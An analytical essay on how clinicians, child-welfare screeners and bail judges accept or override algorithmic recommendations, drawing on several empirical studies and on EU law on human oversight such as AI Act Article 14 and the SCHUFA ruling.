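When there are three possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject the AI's answer and still change their own. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 images of eardrums as chronic otitis media (a perforated eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum), or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time with the AI's answers, 95 of which were right.

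The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They ended with the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases (79%), with their first diagnosis in 90, and with a third one in 14.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) |
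| Rejected it | 26 | 30 | 48 |
| Right after rejecting it | 11 (42%) | 14 (47%) | 8 (17%) |

A doctor who returns to their first diagnosis may be standing by it. If a doctor chooses a third diagnosis, the AI's answer may have made them look again, as some intensive care doctors adapted a treatment plan after disagreeing with it. The doctor may also have forgotten the first diagnosis and simply read the image differently.

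Rejections also differed in whether they helped. Doctors were right after 33 of the 104 rejections and wrong after 71. The AI was wrong about five images, and 13 doctors read each one, so its advice was wrong in 65 assessments. Doctors accepted the wrong advice in 16 of these and rejected it for the right diagnosis in 33, which leaves at most 16 rejections where the doctor and the AI were both wrong. So in at least 55 of the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis, the doctor had turned down a correct one. A hospital that wanted fewer of those mistakes would learn little from the total of 104 and should probably start with the junior residents, who were right after only one rejection in six.

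Some of the 395 acceptances may have had nothing to do with the AI. In 33 assessments, a doctor's first diagnosis was right and matched the AI's, but the doctor gave a wrong one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between readings. The same variation could have moved some doctors from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's, and residents may have learned something in three months. Variation and learning seem unlikely to explain most of a 79% acceptance rate. But the doctors spent a median of only three seconds on each image, so the switches are poor evidence that they weighed the AI's opinion against their own.

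### How selectively clinicians followed the advice

If clinicians rely on advice conditionally, and choose their conditions well, they should follow correct advice more often than wrong advice. Berger and colleagues separate this ability from a general willingness to follow advice. They use signal detection theory, which describes how well people distinguish one kind of event from another. For cases of initial disagreement,

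discrimination = z(correct advice followed) − z(wrong advice followed)

bias = −½ × [z(correct advice followed) + z(wrong advice followed)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A discrimination of zero means that people follow correct and wrong advice equally often. A positive bias means that they tend to keep their own answer, and a negative bias means that they tend to switch.

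| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Dermatologists | 10% | 14% | −0.22 | 1.17 |
| Middle-ear doctors | 84–87% | 25–33% | 1.5 to 1.8 | −0.3 to −0.2 |

The middle-ear figures are ranges because of the 16 uncertain cases. These doctors were much more willing to switch than the dermatologists and much better at switching in the right cases. If people differed only in how willing they were to follow advice, it would be luck if the doctors who followed more correct advice were also more selective. But the comparison is rough because the middle-ear AI was wrong about only five images, so the 25–33% depends heavily on how convincing those mistakes were. The scoring problem also probably makes the dermatologists look less selective than they were.

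Differences between dermatologists give some support to the idea of a single range. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its correct advice but less likely to resist its wrong advice. More experienced dermatologists tended to trust it less and showed the opposite pattern. Trust therefore seems to have affected how often they followed the AI, without helping them choose when to follow it.

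The pattern for confidence was different and closer to conditional reliance. More confident dermatologists were better at resisting wrong advice but not significantly worse at accepting correct advice. However, the dermatologists accepted correct advice so rarely that confidence had little room to lower the rate further. Küper and colleagues also inferred confidence from how close the slider was to either end, and an answer near an end has to move further before it counts as changed.

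A pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians seems to show much heavier reliance (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*). Each participant read 21 short descriptions of patients with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated how much they trusted it. The researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 correct ones (84%).

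Choudhury and colleagues contrast the nurses' acceptance of wrong recommendations with the dermatologists' low reliance, and suggest that the different professions and tasks may explain it. But the two studies measured different things. The nurses gave no answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so accepting a wrong one could mean that the AI had persuaded them or that they would have made the same mistake alone. If we count only final agreement, as in the nurses' study, the dermatologists matched the AI in 625 of the 1,115 cases where it was wrong, or 56%. That figure is somewhat too high because it includes undecided answers, but it is close to the nurses' 50%. The dermatologist had started with the right answer in only 82 of those 625 cases.

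The nurses' acceptance clearly depended on the recommendation, as it would under conditional reliance. But the same pattern would have appeared if they had diagnosed each patient themselves and accepted the recommendations that matched their own diagnoses. A comparison group that diagnosed the same patients without the AI would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

Participants also trusted wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They gave these ratings before learning whether the recommendation was right, so something about the wrong recommendations must have seemed less convincing. But the lower average doesn't show that participants accepted advice they distrusted. Suppose everyone rates correct recommendations 5. Half of them notice no problem with a wrong one, rate it 5 and accept it, while the other half rate it 3 and reject it. Average trust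 falls to 4, although nobody has acted against their own rating.

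## Whether overrides follow the facts of the case or the cost of overriding

The nurses in that pilot study could reject a recommendation without facing consequences, because the patients were invented and nobody would ask about the decision later. At work, a professional who overrides a recommendation often has to give a reason, get a supervisor's approval, or take the blame alone if things go badly.

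If accepting and overriding advice express one graded judgment about the case, people should override more often when the facts are against the advice, and whether a decision counts as an override shouldn't affect it. A judge who thinks a defendant should pay bail would set bail whether that meant following a recommendation, overriding one, or neither. But if overriding is a separate kind of act, changing what counts as an override should change decisions even when the evidence stays the same.

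Both could be partly true, since someone can weigh the evidence carefully and still be reluctant to override.

### Screeners who saw the wrong risk scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare screeners a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call, and it displays the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

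For more than a year, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score, mainly because a fault made some database queries return zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what it should have displayed and compared it with what screeners saw and did. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low, and some families got the mandatory label by mistake. Deliberately showing screeners wrong scores for real families as an experiment would have been unethical.

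The data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the screener had a choice. Screeners sent investigators to about 45% of families both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But they chose different families afterward. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

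Screeners also noticed many of the errors.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, lower than it should have been | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a label whether it was right or wrong, so that requirement can't explain why they overrode the wrong labels more often. They must have found something in the call or the records. The investigators' findings support this. When screeners sent investigators to families with scores of 11 to 15, the investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and for only 15% of the others.

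Screeners were less able to spot scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families with correct scores. As with alarms and silences, a single rate of following the tool would not show this difference.

The supervisor rule seems to have had surprisingly little effect. Families who should have had the label were investigated at about the same rate whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If screeners had been avoiding the trouble of getting approval, they would likely have investigated labelled families more often than equally risky families without the label.

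That is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. If the displayed score made no difference for these families, it isn't clear why introducing the tool did. Perhaps the tool made screeners look more closely at everyone's records, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal an effect.

The study's evidence that people can catch errors is encouraging, but these errors were unusually easy to catch. A score was "wrong" if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, and screeners could look up the records that the tool had missed. They had also learned to do the job without the tool. Someone using a model that works as designed but gives a misleading score for a particular child may have no such records to check.

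The recalculated scores may also be slightly contaminated, because they sometimes used newer information, such as a change in who was thought to have harmed the child. An investigation could produce that information, which would make the recalculated score agree with the decision to investigate. The researchers think such changes had little effect on the scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe ignoring an algorithm and following it blindly as two ends of a broad spectrum, and place the screeners somewhere between them. That is a fair description of the screeners' average behavior, but it doesn't explain why they followed correct labels more often than mistaken ones.

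### Adding a recommendation to a score judges already had

Allegheny County introduced the score and the approval rule together, so it is hard to tell how much screeners were influenced by the tool's information and how much by the difficulty of disagreeing with it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a setting where the prediction was introduced before the recommendation.

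When the police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours and describes the case. The judge takes a few minutes to decide on bail, including whether the defendant must put up money to be released. In 2011, the officers gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. They could tell the judge whether the risk of missing court or being rearrested was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more), but the judge didn't hear the number of points.

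On 8 June 2011, a new state law began to recommend release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Officers calculated the points as before. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Setting money bail for a moderate-risk defendant was therefore an ordinary decision in May, but by July the same decision for a similar defendant counted as an override.

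Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points compared with high-risk defendants, an increase of about half.

This comparison covers everyone from first-time offenders to people just below the high-risk cut-off. To isolate the effect at the cut-off, Albright compared defendants on either side of it. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of this gap had other causes than the recommendation, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for these defendants, who were also less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points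 for the recommendation. This is an increase of almost 40% over the release rate just above the cut-off, where 16% of defendants were released without money bail.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore. If some judges hadn't been told the risk level before, part of the 6.2 points could come from the new information.

To estimate how many judges had been using risk levels, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in release rates there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). It follows that, in percentage points,

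effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high"

The effect of the level is at most about 8.1 points (6.5/0.8), so the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright's main result, that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, comes from this range.

The lower figure depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which uses less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had been using the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the recommendation's effect between about zero and 6.2 points.

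Another of Albright's comparisons doesn't depend on the estimate. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points, so a judge hardly needed a risk level to see that they were low-risk. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. It is hard to attribute that rise to judges learning something new about the defendants.

### Whether judges were avoiding blame

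Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended it. In Albright's model, the judge sets money bail if

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detention

where misconduct means missing court or being rearrested, and the costs are those that the judge expects to bear personally.

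Suppose a judge loses 1 unit by detaining someone and 5 units by being blamed for misconduct, and half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail because they can't pay. The judge then loses 0.5 units on average by setting money bail, and so will set it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge would have set money bail for a defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct before the law but not afterwards, despite having the same opinion of the defendant.

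Albright contrasts this with the theory that recommendations matter only because they reveal the algorithm's prediction. On that theory, the Kentucky recommendation should have had no effect, because judges already knew the risk levels.

Judges might still have learned something from it. A level such as "moderate" only ranks defendants, so a judge could know that someone was moderate-risk without knowing how many moderate-risk defendants miss court. A judge who learned that the state was willing to release these defendants might infer that fewer of them miss court than the judge had thought. This explanation is weaker for people with no criminal history and a minor charge.

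Judges may also have thought that they should respect the legislature's wishes, whether or not anyone would blame them. This resembles Raz's account of authority, in which a directive replaces a person's own reasons. But few judges can have let the recommendation replace their reasons entirely, since they still set money bail in around half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Having to give a reason, even a two-word one, may also have been enough of a nuisance to discourage overrides in a phone call lasting a few minutes.

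The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that New York judges often said they released people only because the law made them. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after prosecutors there obtained low bail for a man who went on to kill, and part of the criticism was that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. There is good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions through something other than the prediction, but little evidence that this was blame.

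Someone who thinks reliance is a range can accept all of this. They can say that the judge's belief about the defendant is still a matter of degree, and that the recommendation changed how strong the belief had to be for the judge to act on it. That is reasonable, but it means a judge can follow more recommendations without giving the algorithm's prediction any more weight.

Studies of miscalculated sentencing recommendations also suggest that judges responded to both the recommendation and the case. Albright notes that Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake still changed the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, research on such errors in Maryland found that judges were more likely to follow mistakenly short recommendations for violent offences, and tended to discount mistakenly high ones.

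The Kentucky effect may be larger than usual. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that these tools have had modest or no effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That is consistent with Albright's finding, because a tool may offer only a prediction, or recommend what judges were already doing. Kentucky's law recommended lenient bail for about 90% of defendants when judges had been giving it to 32%, so their decisions had plenty of room to change.

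### How often bail judges were right to override

The Kentucky results show that judges can change their decisions without new evidence about the defendant, but not whether their overrides were good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined that question using 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

The judges there receive a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and other details about the defendant. By law, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

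This count depends on what qualifies as an override. The researchers counted defendants as released if they paid their bail and as detained if they didn't. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing two defendants, and a judge sets the same bail for both. If only one can pay, the researchers would count one acceptance and one override, although the judge made the same decision twice. The researchers argue that judges often set a high bail in order to detain someone, but a judge can't be sure who will find the money.

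Assessing the quality of the overrides is even harder, because we can see whether someone would commit misconduct only if the judge releases them.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. To compare the judge with the algorithm fairly, we need to know what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Perhaps the judge released 70 of those 80 and detained the other ten, so we don't know what those ten would have done if released.

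Judges may override the algorithm because they disagree with it about who is risky, or because they want to release more or fewer people. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates these reasons. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but wants to release more of them, will override some recommendations and still have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would at that release rate. The misconduct rates will differ only if the judge disagrees with the algorithm about who is risky, so the comparison measures how well judges choose whom to release.

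Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Judges work on a rota, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random within a given shift. Judges therefore see similar defendants, though they release different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for all defendants below that score, including those most judges would detain.

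The researchers repeated this for a range of scores to work out how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. They didn't have to extend the lines very far, because many judges released almost everyone with a low score.

| Defendants released | Misconduct rate among them |
|---|---|
| Those the judges actually released (83%) | 15.9% |
| Everyone (estimate) | 14.7% |
| Everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, just over 80% (estimate) | 13.8% |

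The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants but raised the number who committed misconduct. Out of every 100 defendants, 83 were released, and about 13 of them (15.9%) committed misconduct. If all 100 had been released, about 15 would have.

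The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is fairly reliable. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. Without random assignment, the same assumptions would allow anything from 0% to 98%. The figure for judges who did worse than chance is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

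The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. So caring more about preventing violence than about missed court dates doesn't seem to explain why some judges did badly on this measure. Concern for fairness doesn't seem to explain the errors either, because judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release.

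Most of these judges did poorly on the test of whether overrides follow the facts, though they may have paid close attention to the wrong facts. Angelova and colleagues found that less accurate judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. In a survey, these judges rated demographic factors such as race as far more important than the accurate judges did. The accurate judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

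### Arrests and elections that had nothing to do with the defendant

Some overrides followed events that provided no evidence about the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges acted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The less accurate judges became much more likely to detain people the algorithm rated low-risk, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

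The researchers interpret this as overreaction to a vivid event, which would make it a mistake about the evidence. Albright points out that it also fits a change in the consequences of errors, because a shocking crime may bring lenient judges more public scrutiny. Asking judges for a probability as well as a decision would help show whether they think the next defendant is more dangerous, or think the danger is unchanged but worry more about being wrong.

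Elections are a cleaner test of the cost of overriding, because the date of an election reveals nothing about the people arrested that month. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly after it. Misconduct rates barely changed.

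For these judges, releasing someone against a recommendation to detain had probably become politically dangerous. A judge who follows the recommendation can't be accused of ignoring a warning, and the public will never learn that a detained defendant would have behaved well. If we saw only the acceptance rate, we might think the judges had gained confidence in the algorithm and lost it again within months.

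The judges may have become harsher before elections, with or without an algorithm. One check is whether they also overrode more recommendations to release. If they did, they were probably avoiding leniency, but if they followed both kinds of recommendation more often, they were probably avoiding overrides. Either way, their decisions changed for reasons that had little to do with the defendants.

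Overrides seem to depend on both the facts of the case and the cost of overriding. Screeners in Allegheny County caught many errors even when overriding required approval, while judges in Kentucky changed their decisions when a recommendation was added to a risk level that most of them already knew. A graded judgment about the case may explain some of the behavior in each setting, but not all of it.

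### How European law treats overrides

The European Union's AI Act treats overriding mainly as a power that a person must have. Under *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it.

Under this requirement, the person either has the power or doesn't. The same article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. That comes closer to treating reliance as a matter of degree, but the article doesn't define how much reliance is too much.

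Overriding can still have consequences for someone who has the power to do it. Kentucky judges could override a recommendation with two words, yet the recommendation still changed their decisions. An employee who can override a system with one click may hesitate if a manager will ask about each override.

Article 14 requires extra work to accept a match from an AI system that identifies people from biometric data such as their face. At least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions that include some police and border work. Allegheny County instead required a second person to approve an override of the mandatory label. If the effort of overriding affects what people do, these two designs should lead to different decisions about equally doubtful cases.

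None of this binds companies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas, which lists employment, education and migration among the fields where stand-alone systems count as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

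The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it may apply less widely. They let the Commission limit requirements such as human oversight for some AI in regulated products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company might think it could avoid this rule by having an employee make the final decision.

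The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made that harder in December 2023 with its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might have no effective way to learn how the score was calculated, because the lender doesn't know and the agency could say it had made no decision.

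The SCHUFA ruling is the one that treats reliance as a matter of degree. A lender can draw on a score strongly, slightly or not at all, and the fact that a person could have overridden the score doesn't settle how strongly the lender relied on it. But the law still has to turn that degree into a yes or no, because the protections either apply or they don't. Similarly, a doctor can be more or less confident that a patient has a disease but must decide whether to treat it. The Court didn't say exactly how much a lender must rely on a score to count as drawing on it "strongly".

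It is also unclear what evidence would prove this. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. That is strong evidence that the score mattered, but, as with any agreement rate, the refusals may include applicants whom the banks would have refused anyway because of their incomes and debts. To separate these applicants from the rest, a court would need to know how a bank treats similar applicants when it has no score.

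### Why an override rate can't show effective oversight

A regulator can't tell from the override rate alone whether human oversight works. A rate of zero could mean that people approve everything without thinking, or that they check carefully and the system has made no mistakes.

A higher override rate doesn't show that oversight is working either. The bail judges overrode 18% of recommendations, and most of them did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode and how accurate they were. The more and less accurate judges overrode at similar rates, for defendants with similar risk scores and records. This fits the arithmetic of two-option decisions. If 70 of 100 recommendations are correct, people who override 30 can be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate.

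The lack of a relationship between skill and override rate is not conclusive, because there were only 62 judges and the researchers couldn't measure each one precisely. They also defined high-skill judges generously, as those with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so a judge with an 80% probability would have counted. A sharper division between good and bad judges might reveal a difference in how often they override. But nothing in the results suggests that a regulator could identify good judges by their override rates.

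Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to oversight. If a county stopped requiring supervisors to approve overrides, screeners might override more often without examining cases more carefully. Before an election, judges might override fewer recommendations to detain without trusting the algorithm more. A regulator who set a target for overrides would discourage people from accepting advice, and they could meet the target by rejecting recommendations at random.

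Comparing how often people override good advice with how often they override bad advice would give better evidence of oversight than either rate alone. In Allegheny County, screeners closed 34% of all cases with the mandatory label and 43% of those where the label was a mistake. The county could calculate the second figure only because it had discovered the fault and knew what the scores should have been.
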